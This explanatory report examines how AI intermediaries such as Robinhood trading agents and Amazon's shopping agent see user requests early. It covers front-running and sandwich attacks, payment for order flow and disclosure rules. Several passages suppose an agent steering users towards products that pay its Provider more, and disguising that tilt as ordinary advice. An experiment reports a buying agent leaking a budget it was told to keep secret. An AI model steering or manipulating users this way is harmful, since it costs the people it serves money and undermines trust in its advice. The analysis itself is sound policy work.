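# Disclosure and access rules for AI intermediaries that see user requests first

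## Who sees a user's request before anyone else

An AI intermediary is an AI system, together with the firm that runs it, that receives a person's request and then passes it on or carries it out. Examples include a chatbot that turns a typed sentence into a stock order and a shopping assistant that picks a product and pays for it. The firm learns what the person wants before the shops, brokers and trading firms that could compete to supply it. It can use that head start to help the person, by searching widely and buying at a good moment, or use it against them. Stockbrokers have a similar head start over the rest of the market, and securities regulators have spent decades writing rules about it. Those rules are the longest record of what such a firm can be required to disclose, keep confidential, achieve for its customers and make available to others.

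Most of the new cases involve AI agents. According to *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), an agent runs on the same kind of language model as a chatbot, but instead of returning text and waiting for the next prompt, it carries out a task in several steps, using outside tools, with little human involvement. Software cannot hold a licence or pay a fine, so any legal duty has to fall on the Provider, meaning the firm that develops or operates the agent.

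### The route of an ordinary stock order

A share has two prices at any moment. The bid is the highest price at which somebody is ready to buy, and the offer (or ask) is the lowest price at which somebody is ready to sell. The gap between them is the spread. If the bid is $10.00 and the offer is $10.02, a customer who buys a share and immediately sells it loses two cents, and whoever took the other side of both trades earns them.

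An exchange, such as the New York Stock Exchange, is a market where traders post bids and offers publicly. Ordinary investors reach it only through a broker, a firm that takes customers' orders and arranges the trades. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warns in its guide *Trade Execution* (2013) that many people with online accounts wrongly assume they have a direct connection to the market. The broker decides whether to send each order to an exchange, to an electronic network that matches buyers with sellers, or to a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy or sell at publicly quoted prices. The broker can also fill the order from its own firm's stock of shares, which is called internalisation.

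Market makers that specialise in small investors' orders are called wholesalers. A wholesaler typically buys from one customer, sells to another and keeps part of the spread. Wholesalers commonly pay brokers with many customers for their order flow, the steady stream of orders those brokers control.

### One order through a Robinhood agent

On 27 May 2026 the US broker Robinhood, which had nearly 28 million customers, opened its platform to AI agents that customers bring from elsewhere. According to Robinhood (2026) at launch, a customer opens a dedicated "agentic" account, moves money into it, and connects an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to outside services. The agent can spend only the money in that account. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time.

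The agent has much broader permission to read account data than to trade. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read the customer's account numbers, positions, balances, order history and watchlists across all of their Robinhood accounts. Customers can connect platforms including Claude, ChatGPT and Grok.

The Information, a technology news site, reported more than 70,000 agentic accounts at Robinhood by early July. By 29 September more than 150,000 customers had opened one, and agents were using the broker's tools almost 30 million times a day, according to Robinhood (2026). That is roughly 200 uses per account per day, but checking a price counts as a use just as placing a trade does. The accounts still hold little of the platform's money. On the third-quarter earnings call, Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, put their assets at over $250 million,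 against almost $400 billion on the whole platform (金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026, in Chinese).

Suppose a customer tells an AI agent connected to Robinhood, at 10 a.m., to buy $200 of Ford shares if the price falls 2% that day. (Robinhood gives its customers a very similar example.) The request goes first to the AI company whose model the customer chose, because the model normally runs on that company's computers. From then on, the company's systems hold the name of the stock, the amount and the trigger. They may also hold the customer's reasons and, through the Robinhood connection, the rest of the customer's portfolio. The company's own terms determine whether it stores any of this or lets its staff look at it.

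At ten o'clock, Robinhood knows much less than the AI company. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools an agent could call in the early version of the product. The agent could fetch price quotes for up to 20 stocks at a time, simulate an order to get warnings, place an order and cancel it. Robinhood gets a hint if the agent checks Ford's price with its quote tool every few minutes, but not if the agent gets prices elsewhere. It learns whether the user is buying or selling, and how much, only when the agent simulates or places the order. If that happens when Ford drops at two in the afternoon, the AI company has known four hours longer than Robinhood.

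Robinhood Financial, which deals with the customer, passes the order to a sister firm, Robinhood Securities, which chooses where to send it. Robinhood Financial's *Held NMS Stocks and Options Order Routing Public Report* (2026), a quarterly filing required by US rules, lists the destinations. In April 2026, for stocks in the S&P 500 index of large US companies, 35.27% of the orders it covers went to Virtu Americas and 27.38% to Citadel Securities. G1 Execution Services, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading took most of the rest. All five are trading firms, and no exchange is on the list.

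But the $200 Ford order may not follow that path. Robinhood Financial's percentages exclude orders for a dollar amount and orders that include a fraction of a share. Robinhood Financial also notes that Robinhood Securities may fill all or part of a fractional order for its own account. So the broker's affiliate could be selling the customer some of the Ford shares. If customers often give their agents instructions in dollars, as in Robinhood's examples, the percentages are a poor guide to where agents' orders end up.

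The public feed of completed US stock trades shows each trade's price, size and time, but not the customer's name. The SEC's guide describes slower records: monthly reports from trading venues on the quality of their prices, quarterly routing reports from brokers, and a customer's right to ask where their own orders went over the previous six months. All of these records start when an order reaches the broker, and nobody publishes anything comparable about the four hours before that.

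| Party | What it learns | When | Position under securities law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Stock, amount, trigger, perhaps the reasons and the whole portfolio | As the customer types | Unsettled |
| Robinhood Financial | Stock, direction and amount; perhaps earlier price checks | When the agent simulates or places the order | Registered broker-dealer |
| Robinhood Securities | The order, part of which it may fill itself | Moments later | Registered broker-dealer |
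| Wholesaler | The order and the broker it came from | On receiving the order, before the public | Registered broker-dealer |
| Everyone else | Price, size and time | After the trade | Not applicable |

### The gap at the start of the chain

The AI company sees the order for the longest time and in the most detail, and its legal position is the least clear. Robinhood says in its launch statement that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". The customer bears the risk of whatever the agent does, and once the customer's data reaches the AI company, that company's terms govern it. Robinhood also promises in the statement that, when a trade looks wrong, its support staff can review what the customer asked the agent to do. This is slightly at odds with the disclaimer and suggests that at least some of the instruction reaches the broker afterwards.

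Robinhood promises customers in *Stock, ETF, and options order routing* that it doesn't share their order information with anyone before sending the order to a market maker. The promise may well be accurate, but in an agentic account the AI company has the information before Robinhood does, so a broker's promise about sharing can't protect that information.

Lawyers at the firm Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, think the disclaimers leave the hard questions open. US law regulates anyone who acts as a "broker" or gives "investment advice" for pay, and they consider it unsettled whether those rules cover an autonomous trading agent's developer, the platform that connects it or the firm that licenses it. They expect the SEC may end up deciding case by case through enforcement, with years of litigation to follow. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* for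 *Fortune*, reports Robinhood's position that hosting agents is not financial advice and that using one is something like asking the internet or a friend. The comparison is weak here because a friend with a stock tip does not usually hear the same kind of request from thousands of other people, or place the order. Lawmakers have also questioned the SEC about agentic trading, which eToro, Public and Coinbase support too by letting customers connect agents.

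In late September Robinhood added its own agents to its app, running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. With these agents, the customer types the instruction into the broker's app, so Robinhood can now have the full wording, including the trigger, as early as the AI company does. The customer approves each trade unless they switch that setting off, and Robinhood has signed agreements under which the AI companies retain no data, as 卜 reported in Chinese in *睡着觉也能炒股？*. Trade approval protects against unwanted trades, but the instruction has already passed through both firms by the time the approval request appears. Zero retention does more because it stops an AI company from building up a store of customers' plans. However, the model still processes a plan while it is live, and the agreements are for Robinhood's built-in agents, so they would not cover an agent that a customer brings from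 outside. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the product page for the built-in agents, carries the same "does not control, supervise" disclaimer, although Robinhood chose the menu of models.

The head start may soon get longer. Robinhood has announced "Loops", standing instructions, such as a trading strategy, that an agent repeats around the clock. Each instruction reveals a series of future orders at once.

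### A purchase through Amazon's agent

Shopping has the same structure, but with fewer records. In April 2025 Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", an agent in the Amazon app that goes to other companies' websites to buy products Amazon does not stock. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of "Alexa for Shopping". Genasci Smith and colleagues describe that service as drawing on a user's full shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend products and make purchases.

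Suppose a shopper asks Amazon's shopping agent for a waterproof jacket under $150. Amazon immediately sees the request and the price limit, and can combine them with years of the shopper's earlier purchases. It can then show a jacket from its own warehouse, show one from a company that advertises with it, or send the agent to an outside shop. An outside shop learns of the request only if the agent comes to it to buy, so the shops that aren't chosen have no chance to offer a jacket for $120. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether profit margins and advertising relationships affect the result.

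Amazon takes the request like a broker, sells goods itself like a wholesaler, and runs the marketplace where other sellers compete. Some securities firms also combine such roles (Robinhood Securities both routes orders and fills fractions of them), but they work under registration and reporting rules written for that combination. Anyone can also check a stock price against the best bid and offer at the moment of the trade, whereas there is no official best offer for a jacket. Genasci Smith and colleagues base their worry about steering on Amazon's incentives and do not report a measured case. Without a public benchmark or routing reports, an outsider would find steering hard to measure.

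### What makes a view privileged

An intermediary has a privileged view of a request when it knows about the request before the parties who could compete to fill it or trade on it, and can act on that knowledge without others seeing.

Each condition rules something out. A telecoms company that carries an encrypted order has the data early but can't read it. A trader who posts a bid on an exchange tells the whole market at once, so nobody has a lead. A stallholder who hears a customer ask for apples and then raises the price on the sign has acted on early knowledge, but the customer can see the change and go to another stall. The AI company in the Ford example easily meets the first condition. It can meet the second without a trading desk, because it could have the agent favour one stock over another, suggest a different time to buy, or sell what it knows to someone who does trade. It meets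 the third because the customer sees a notification that the trade happened but has little means of telling whether the company's interests influenced the advice before it. None of this implies that any AI company has done these things, and a firm can meet all three conditions and still act honestly.

It is easy to file all this under privacy, and agents do raise a serious privacy problem. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with access to many parts of a person's life could infer illness, money trouble or immigration status from data it gathered for unrelated tasks. But that harm does not depend on timing: a leaked diagnosis can hurt someone years later. A privileged view is valuable mainly while the request is pending. News that somebody wanted $200 of Ford at two o'clock is nearly worthless by five past. The usual privacy remedies therefore only partly fit. Deleting the data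 every evening comes too late, and removing the customer's name hardly helps, because a trader who wants to get in ahead of an order needs to know the stock, the direction and the size, and has no use for the name. (One $200 order moves nothing. Thousands of agents with the same trigger might.)

Insider trading is different again. In the standard case, someone connected with a company, for example a director, trades on facts about it that the public lacks, such as next week's profit figures. Doing so breaks a duty to keep those facts confidential or to stay out of the market. The holder of a privileged view may know only public facts about Ford, but it also knows that a customer is about to buy. That information is about demand and comes from the customer, who is also the person most likely to lose if it is misused. The two cases can overlap when one client's order is large enough to move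 the price by itself.

Four kinds of obligation can apply to a firm in this position. Disclosure rules make it reveal its conflicts of interest and where requests go, such as which wholesaler got the order and who paid whom. Limits on use forbid it to exploit what it has seen, for example by trading ahead of the customer, and may require it to keep staff who see orders separate from staff who trade. Duties about conduct and results cover how well the firm serves the user. A broker must seek the most favourable terms reasonably available, and a stricter duty would require the firm to act in the user's interest throughout. Access duties make a firm that controls a gateway admit users or competitors on published terms without unreasonable discrimination. In the jacket example, other sellers could be allowed to bid for the request while it is still open, which would shorten Amazon's head start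 rather than restrict how Amazon uses it.

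## How an early view of requests turns into profit

An AI intermediary that knows what a user is about to buy can profit from that knowledge in four ways. It can trade ahead of the user, take the other side of the trade, steer the user towards whoever pays it most, or sell what the request reveals and learn from it. The user loses in some of these cases and gains in others. Most of the measurements come from stock and cryptocurrency markets, where trades leave public records. There is much less evidence on shopping agents, though one recent experiment is directly relevant.

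### Trading ahead of the user

Front-running means trading ahead of a customer's order to profit from the price move that the order will cause. When the customer is buying, the trader buys first, the customer's purchase pushes the price up, and the trader sells. Securities rules restrict this practice by brokers. Outsiders can rarely detect it in the stock market because public trade records don't name the traders. A public blockchain records every step in a shared ledger that anyone can read.

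The arithmetic is also simple on automated blockchain exchanges. A program holds a pool of two currencies and trades with anyone at a price set by a formula, rather than matching buyers with sellers. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and 3,000,000 USDC (a token designed to be worth one dollar). Ignoring fees, the amount of ETH, x, times the amount of USDC, y, must stay constant, here at 3 billion. One ETH costs about 3,000 USDC at the start, and each purchase of ETH raises the price of the next.

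A user spends 30,000 USDC. The pool now holds 3,030,000 USDC, so it must hold 3,000,000,000 ÷ 3,030,000 = 990.10 ETH, and the user receives the other 9.90 ETH. Suppose instead that an attacker sees the order and spends 60,000 USDC first.

| Step | USDC in pool | ETH in pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3,000,000 | 1,000.00 | |
| Attacker spends 60,000 USDC | 3,060,000 | 980.39 | Attacker gets 19.61 ETH |
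| User spends 30,000 USDC | 3,090,000 | 970.87 | User gets 9.52 ETH |
| Attacker sells 19.61 ETH | 3,028,830 | 990.48 | Attacker gets 61,170 USDC |

Traders call this a sandwich because the attacker's two trades surround the user's. The attacker gains about 1,170 USDC, all of it from the user. The user ends up with 0.38 ETH less than without the attack, which is worth about the same amount at the pool's closing price.

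Slippage limits and fees make the attack less profitable. An order normally carries a slippage limit, the worst price the user will accept. If the user refuses anything more than 1% below the expected 9.90 ETH, the attacker can spend only about 15,200 USDC before the user's order fails, and the gain drops from 1,170 USDC to about 300. The 0.3% fee per trade that many pools charge would, on its own, cut the 1,170 USDC to about 810. For small orders in a large pool, fees make the attack unprofitable. A 200 USDC order would lose about 8 USDC to the same attack, while the attacker would pay about 360 USDC in fees. Small orders are exposed mainly in thin pools, where a little money moves the price a lot.

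An AI agent that writes the order knows the slippage limit, often because the user has told it the most they would pay. An attacker needs that number to choose the right trade size.

Some trades placed next to a user's order cost the user nothing. If no attacker is involved, ETH costs about 3,060 USDC in the pool after the 30,000 USDC purchase. If it still costs 3,000 elsewhere, a trader can buy 9.90 ETH there for about 29,700 USDC, sell it into the pool for 30,000 and keep roughly 300. This doesn't affect the user, who already has their 9.90 ETH. Traders call this back-running, and it also depends on learning about the order early, since the fastest trader gets the profit.

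### What private routing prevents and what it concentrates

Pending orders on Ethereum traditionally wait in the mempool, a public queue that anyone can read. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.79 million sandwich attacks by 195 bots on orders from this queue between July 2023 and June 2026. Many users now send their orders privately to block builders, the firms that arrange transactions into the next block of the ledger. The share of trades on Ethereum's automated exchanges that passed through the public queue fell from 60% to below 20% over the period. Heimbach and colleagues found 30,607 attacks on private orders.

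That count is conservative because it includes only bots that specialise in private orders. Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*, counted any attack with a private victim. For November and December 2024, they confirmed 117,581 attacks on public orders and 2,932 on private ones, and the private victims lost about $409,000. Their totals imply that attackers hit roughly one in 30 public trades and one in 2,800 private ones. Many of the private trades come from professional bots, which are poor targets, so the protection for an ordinary user is probably smaller than that ratio suggests, though it still looks large.

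Within 60 days of their first recorded attack, 37% of victims had used private routing for the first time, and after a seventh attack the share was 54%. Some would have switched anyway, since private routing grew from 32% to 50% of all Ethereum transactions between November 2024 and February 2025. Many victims traded again on the day they were attacked, and Mancino and Rezzoli think most of them had not noticed the attack.

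Private routing reduces the number of parties who can see an order, which makes the view more valuable to those who remain. Ethereum occasionally discards a block that arrived too late, exposing the private orders inside it before a later block includes them. Heimbach and colleagues found that when such an order leaked only this way, the median attack netted about $37. When the order also reappeared in the public queue, the median was one cent, because competing bots had bid away most of the gain in fees. The user loses in both cases, but an attacker with little competition keeps far more of the money.

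A few bots carry out most of the specialised attacks on private orders. Heimbach and colleagues traced all 30,607 attacks in their data to seven bots. Similar code and shared funding suggest that the seven belong to one operator. Mancino and Rezzoli found that one bot made about 65% of the private attacks in the two months they studied.

To find out how these bots saw private orders, Heimbach and colleagues first checked the block builders, who receive the orders in readable form, and found that attacks did not cluster in any one builder's blocks. They then looked at order-flow auctions, which show private orders to trading bots, take bids for the right to back-run each order, and return part of the proceeds to the user. About 63% of the victims appeared in the records of at least one auction service.

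Two of the services, MEV-Share and MEVBlocker, reveal only part of each order. MEV-Share publishes a scrambled identifier, and MEVBlocker mixes real orders with decoys. A bot that watches both can scramble MEVBlocker's identifiers in the same way and look for matches to pick out the real orders. Each feed may therefore be reasonably safe alone but unsafe when combined with the other. A third service, Blink, gives approved bots the full order and relies on vetting them. Blink appears in the records of 62% of the victims whom Heimbach and colleagues could link to any auction, but that does not prove the attacker got the orders there. The Blink data also came from Flashbots, which runs the competing MEV-Share and employs one of the paper's authors.

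Solana, another large blockchain, has no public queue. Orders go directly to the next few validators, the computers that take turns producing blocks. Heimbach and colleagues still counted 28 million attacks there, with gross profits of $383 million. Until early 2025, attacks clustered around particular validators. The clusters faded after large investors withdrew support from the suspected validators, but the attacks continued, and the victims were now concentrated among users of a few trading apps. Users of one app, Axiom, made up 41% of victims in the second quarter of 2025, and from then on their share of victims was 13 to 21 times their share of trading.

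These apps build and send orders for their users, so they are the closest existing parallel to an AI trading agent. But the figures don't prove that the apps leak orders, because their users may just trade more obscure tokens in thin pools, where attacks are more profitable. Counting only attacks with a single victim also cuts Axiom's ratio roughly in half.

Mispriced tokens can inflate dollar totals for sandwich attacks. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a 2026 post on the Flashbots forum, traces 99% of a month's estimated sandwich profits on one public dashboard to three trades in nearly worthless tokens. One user had swapped $1.44, and the dashboard recorded a loss of $1.79 million because it valued unsold tokens at absurd prices. Flashbots sells protection and has an interest in how safe trading looks, but the arithmetic is easy to follow. Heimbach and colleagues count an attack only if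 the bot resold nearly everything it had bought, which should avoid most of this pricing error.

An attacker can sometimes profit without seeing the order. On Base, another blockchain, three wallets sold a similar amount of currency about every two minutes, more than 230 times. A bot placed its trades around the expected sales, apparently without seeing any pending orders. Only about half its attempts made money, and it grossed $206. An AI agent that repeats a standing instruction on a schedule could create the same pattern with much larger sums, and the Provider would not have to guess the schedule.

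Private routing also changes which builders win the business of building blocks. In *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Ethereum from September 2023 to August 2025. They identified 75 streams of transactions that went disproportionately to particular builders and supplied about 71% of builders' trading revenue. That 71% includes revenue from trading bots' own transactions as well as ordinary users' orders. No builder had more than 20% of the market in late 2022, but by September 2024 two builders together held 87.7%.

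*From Competition to Centralization* (2024) attributes the concentration among builders to exclusive deals. In its model, the market stays competitive when all builders have equal speed and equal access to orders. In practice, those who control valuable orders can't share them widely without trusting every recipient, so they make exclusive deals with a few large builders, and smaller ones struggle to win blocks. Zhang and colleagues found that exclusive orders helped the two leading builders rise, but that the leaders later kept their share without depending on those orders. They blame the design of the market instead. On either account, users who hide their orders from the public end up relying on a few firms.

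### Taking the other side

An intermediary can also profit by being the user's counterparty, as wholesalers are in the US stock market. Suppose the best public bid for a share is $10.00 and the best public offer is $10.02. The midpoint, $10.01, is a common estimate of what the share is worth at that moment. A customer could buy 100 shares on an exchange at $10.02, but the broker instead sends the order to a wholesaler, which sells the shares from its own account at $10.018.

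The customer paid 0.2 cents a share less than the public offer, or 20 cents less on the whole order. Brokers call this price improvement. The effective spread is twice the gap between the price paid and the midpoint, or 2 × 0.8 cents = 1.6 cents. Doubling the gap makes it comparable with the quoted spread, which covers both a purchase and a sale. The quoted spread is 2 cents, so the customer paid 80% of it.

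The wholesaler sold at 0.8 cents above the midpoint, a margin of 80 cents on the order. It may use part of that margin to pay the broker for sending the order, which is called payment for order flow. Ernst and Spatt, in *Payment for Order Flow and the Retail Trading Experience*, put the average payment at 20 cents per 100 shares, which would leave the wholesaler 60 cents. A dollar costs the wholesaler the same whether it goes to the broker or the customer, so the two compete directly for the money. If the 20 cents had gone to the customer, the price would have been $10.016 and the effective spread 60% of the quoted one.

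The customer may still do better when the broker is paid for routing orders. Large US brokers used to charge about $5 a trade, and the payments helped make zero commissions possible. At 20 cents per 100 shares, a broker would need to route 2,500 shares to collect $5. On a 100-share order, the customer gives up perhaps 20 cents and saves $5.

Wholesalers can afford all this because of who their customers are. A market maker's main risk is selling to someone who knows more. If a wholesaler sells at $10.018 and the price jumps to $10.05 a few minutes later, the wholesaler has lost 3.2 cents a share. Economists call losses to better-informed traders adverse selection.

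In a simple model, one in five buyers on the exchange knows that the price is about to rise by 5 cents, and the rest know nothing. A market maker who sells at 1 cent above the midpoint gains 1 cent on each of four trades and loses 4 cents on the fifth. It breaks even, so the offer stands at $10.02. Now suppose that only one in 25 of the broker's small customers knows about the rise. A wholesaler that sells to them at 0.2 cents above the midpoint breaks even, because 24 gains of 0.2 cents cover one loss of 4.8 cents. If it sells to them at $10.018 instead, it expects to make 0.6 cents a share after these losses. It pays the broker 0.2 cents and keeps 0.4 cents towards its costs and profit.

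Ernst and Spatt point out that small investors' orders are also attractive because each one is probably a one-off, whereas an order from an anonymous institution may be the first part of a much larger purchase that will push the price up. They also note that brokers who take no payment still send almost all their share orders to wholesalers, because wholesalers can offer better prices than exchanges to customers they know to be mostly uninformed.

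When uninformed orders leave the exchange, everyone else may bear the cost. Better-informed traders make up more of what remains, so market makers there must widen their quotes. Ernst and Spatt describe this effect as widely recognised. In the same model, if the small customers had stayed and placed a quarter of all orders on the exchange, the share of informed buyers there would have been 16% instead of 20%. Customers would have faced a break-even offer 0.8 cents above the midpoint, or $10.018.

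That is exactly what the wholesaler charged. In this case the customer's 20 cents of price improvement comes entirely from the wider quote and saves the customer nothing, while all the other buyers on the exchange pay 0.2 cents a share more. The wholesaler's customer gains if small customers make up less of the trading and loses if they make up more. The model ignores the minimum price steps that limit exchange quotes, and its numbers are invented, but its assumption that small customers make up a quarter of trading is close to retail investors' share of US trading volume in 2021.

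AI trading agents could erode the advantage that makes these orders valuable. According to Ernst and Spatt, brokers whose clients tend to trade in the same direction get less price improvement, even when those clients are unsophisticated. If thousands of people use the same model and it reacts to news in the same way for all of them, their orders will arrive together and move the price. A wholesaler would then have reason to offer them worse prices, and the users might never learn why.

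Amazon also takes the other side of the trade when it fills a shopping request from its own warehouse, but nobody can work out an effective spread for a jacket because jackets have no official best offer. Amazon's jacket may well be the best deal, since Amazon saves the cost of dealing with another seller. Amazon could also keep the profitable requests and pass the rest to other sellers.

### Steering for pay

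An intermediary that sells nothing itself can still earn money by choosing which seller gets the sale. Suppose a user asks an agent for headphones and two pairs would suit equally well. One costs $240 and its seller pays an 8% commission. The other costs $200 and its seller pays 2%. The agent's provider earns $19.20 on the more expensive pair and $4.00 on the cheaper one. Recommending the more expensive pair earns the provider $15.20 more and costs the user $40 more.

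The Provider does not have to steer every user to the more expensive pair. If 1,000 people make the same request and the agent moves 100 of them to that pair, the Provider earns $1,520 more and those users spend $4,000 more. Each of them sees a normal recommendation for a decent product. Even if every seller paid the Provider a commission and the Provider disclosed it, an individual user could not tell from the disclosure whether the commission decided the recommendation.

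Equal commission rates would not remove the Provider's incentive to favour the more expensive pair. If both sellers paid 5%, the Provider would earn $12 on the $240 pair and $10 on the $200 pair. A flat fee per sale would remove that incentive, though the Provider would still earn more if the user bought something than if they bought nothing.

When agents choose on commission, sellers also have a reason to raise commissions instead of cutting prices. To match the $19.20 commission, the seller of the $200 pair would have to pay 9.6%, or $15.20 more per sale. It could use the same money to cut its price to about $185.

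Stockbrokers have partly solved this problem. Ernst and Spatt report that a broker that takes payment for order flow typically charges every wholesaler the same rate or formula, so it earns nothing extra by picking one that gives customers worse prices. But wholesalers pay much more for orders in options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price, than for orders in shares. About two-thirds of all payment for order flow comes from options. Robinhood earned 54% of its 2021 revenue from these payments on shares and options together, so its revenue depended heavily on what its customers chose to trade.

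A uniform rate therefore removes the incentive to send an order to the wrong place, but intermediaries can still profit from encouraging the wrong order. AI agents make this worse because they talk to the user before there is an order. A broker's app can display options prominently, while an agent can answer "what should I do with $500?", and a slight tilt towards the product that earns the intermediary more would look like ordinary advice.

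### Revealing requests and learning from them

An intermediary can also sell its early view of requests, as appears to happen on Solana. *Quants are paying $4,000 a month to front-run Solana trades* (Wise, 2026) reports that the developer Andrei Vacariu traced payments linked to a private feed of pending trades. Everstake, which runs one of Solana's larger validators, sells the feed for $4,000 a month. Vacariu alleges that other validators receive at least 10 SOL (about $1,000) a month for supplying the orders they see, and that users can't opt out or tell which validators take part. Everstake says it filters the feed to prevent front-running and does not encourage the practice. If the allegation is right, these validators earn money from their early view without trading.

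In shopping, the valuable secret is the most a user would pay, and an AI agent can reveal it without anyone selling it. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had a language model shop for wireless headphones by talking with a sales agent that stocked five models priced from $49.99 to $399.99. They set the buyer's maximum price at six levels from $50 to $500 and ran 720 conversations, 60 at each level in each of two conditions. In one condition, the buying agent got a dollar budget and strict instructions to keep it secret. In the other, it got no figure, only a description of the shopper, such as a graduate student watching every dollar or a consultant who flies often. A separate agent then read each conversation and estimated the buyer's maximum price.

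With the verbal descriptions, the average estimate ranged from $88 for the student to $510 for a serious audiophile. The estimate rose by $1.00 for each extra dollar in the true maximum (95% confidence interval $0.96 to $1.05). With the secret budgets, it rose by only $0.21, and the average estimates ranged from $111 to $222, so a seller could tell little about any one buyer. The typical error was $48 with the verbal descriptions and $92 with the secret budgets.

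The agent's mentions of the shopper's circumstances explain little of the slope. When Alavi and Nozari removed every reference to jobs, lifestyle, possessions and money from the finished conversations, the slope barely moved, to 0.93. The remaining clues were in how the agent shopped. An agent acting for the student hesitated over the $40 gap between two models, while one acting for the audiophile asked about technical specifications and did not object to the $399.99 price. Removing financial words from the descriptions given to the agent lowered the slope to 0.85, and rewriting the descriptions and instructions left it at about 1.00.

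Telling the agent to keep the budget secret can't do much to prevent this, because the agent reveals the budget by doing its job well. Human shoppers give similar hints, but a seller dealing with an agent can use them more easily because it gets a complete written record and can run the same analysis on every customer.

The slope of 1.00 may not reflect the accuracy a real shop would achieve. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the buyer, the seller and the reader of the conversations, and it may be unusually good at interpreting its own habits. The researchers assigned the "true" maximum prices to invented shoppers, and no real person's spending confirmed them. When the researchers removed prices from the conversations, the estimates kept the right order but lost their scale, and the audiophile's average rose to $1,390. The sales agent never used the estimates to charge anyone more. The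 evidence that the leak occurs looks solid for this model, but how much it would cost real shoppers is unknown.

Suppose a shop pays $90 for headphones and sells them to everyone for $150. If it learns that the consultant would pay up to $200, it can quote $190 and take $40 that the consultant would have kept. But if it learns that another shopper would pay only $120, it can quote $115 and make a sale it would otherwise have missed, which benefits both sides. Earlier research that Alavi and Nozari cite found that personalised prices raised sellers' profits substantially and had mixed effects on consumers.

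Alavi and Nozari suggest three defences: a go-between that turns the user's description into a generic query before the seller's agent sees it, descriptions that change between sessions, and pooling buyers so that a seller can't link a conversation to a person. All three make the agent somewhat less useful to the individual. The go-between also has the same problem as private routing, since it sees every description in full and users have to trust it.

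A Provider can learn from requests without revealing any of them. If 5,000 people a month ask a shopping platform for a waterproof jacket under $100 and few of them buy one, the platform learns of this unmet demand before any manufacturer does. It can then have such a jacket made and offer it to people who ask for one later.

### Who bears the cost

Trading ahead of a user's order harms the user whenever it works. The loss can be trivial if the order is small, the market is deep or the price limit is tight, but the user gets nothing in return. Steering harms the user when the commission changes the recommendation and the more expensive product isn't worth the extra price to them. Leaking users' maximum prices harms those willing to pay more than the usual price, and can help those only willing to pay less.

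Competitors lose in more cases. A shop the agent passes over loses a sale even if the user is happy with the choice. Smaller block builders lose when valuable orders go only to large ones. Wholesaling can benefit the customer while other investors pay wider spreads on the exchange and other market makers get no chance to bid for the order. A platform that uses shoppers' requests to design its own jacket may give them exactly what they wanted, but it puts manufacturers who could not see those requests at a disadvantage.

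Some uses of an early view may harm nobody. Back-running takes nothing from the user and moves the pool's price back towards the price elsewhere, but the trader has to see the order first and could use the same information to sandwich it. A wholesaler helps the customer if it charges less than any exchange would have charged had the order been sent there. In both cases someone else still profits from the user's order. The user can reasonably ask for a share of that profit, and order-flow auctions already pay one.

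## Disclosing payments and where requests are sent

US law allows wholesalers to pay brokers for order flow, provided that brokers disclose the payments and still seek good prices for their customers. The SEC has taken this position since at least the early 1990s. In the 2023 law review article *A Disclosure Gap in the Market for Order Flow*, Nathanson explains that the agency recognised an "inherent" conflict of interest in the payments but did not treat them as necessarily a breach of a broker's duties. The system therefore depends heavily on people reading brokers' disclosures and acting on them.

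### What brokers disclose, and when

Rule 607 requires a broker to describe its payment arrangements when a customer opens an account and once a year afterwards. Rule 10b-10 requires the broker to send a confirmation after each trade, stating whether it takes payment for order flow. The customer can write in to ask for the source and nature of the payment on that trade.

Rule 606 also requires brokers to publish a routing report every quarter. The broker lists the ten venues that received the most orders, plus any other venue that received at least 5% of them. For each venue, the report gives the share of orders of each type, such as market orders (buy now at the best available price) and limit orders (buy only at this price or better), and describes any payment or profit-sharing arrangement. The report leaves out orders that a customer directed to a particular venue and "not held" orders,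 in which the customer gives the broker discretion over time and price.

The online broker Ally Invest's report for the second quarter of 2026 is a typical example. In April, Ally sent 29.01% of its customers' S&P 500 orders to Citadel Securities, which paid 23.3 cents per 100 shares on market orders, and 27.66% to G1 Execution Services, which paid 22.1 cents. For options, four trading firms each paid a little under 50 cents per contract, which normally covers 100 shares. Ally admits that higher payments generally go with less price improvement for the customer, though it says it does not negotiate for that trade-off.

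The payments come with a condition that could matter for AI agents. Ally regularly attests to each trading firm that substantially all of its orders come from natural persons and not from trading algorithms "or other computerized methods". It is unclear whether an agent's order counts as coming from a natural person. In the Ford example, a person chose the stock, the amount and the trigger, but software decided when to place the order. "Substantially all" allows a few such orders. If agents placed a large share of a broker's orders, a trading firm could reasonably refuse to pay the retail rate for them, and brokers would have to count them separately. The public can't count them at present, because Rule 606 reports do not distinguish orders placed by people from orders placed by AI agents.

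A broker's report can understate what wholesalers paid if a sister firm keeps part of the payment. Robinhood Securities collects the wholesalers' payments and passes 80% of them to Robinhood Financial, whose report for the first quarter of 2026 lists only the amounts it received. A rate of 40 cents in that report means the wholesaler paid 50 cents.

Anyone can add up the figures in the reports, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, keeps a public list of them. The rating agency Moody's did so for 14 large brokers and found payments in 2025 of $3 billion for options, $1.2 billion for shares outside the S&P 500 and $0.2 billion for shares in it, according to Investment Executive. About 27% of US share trading and 51% of options trading involved such a payment.

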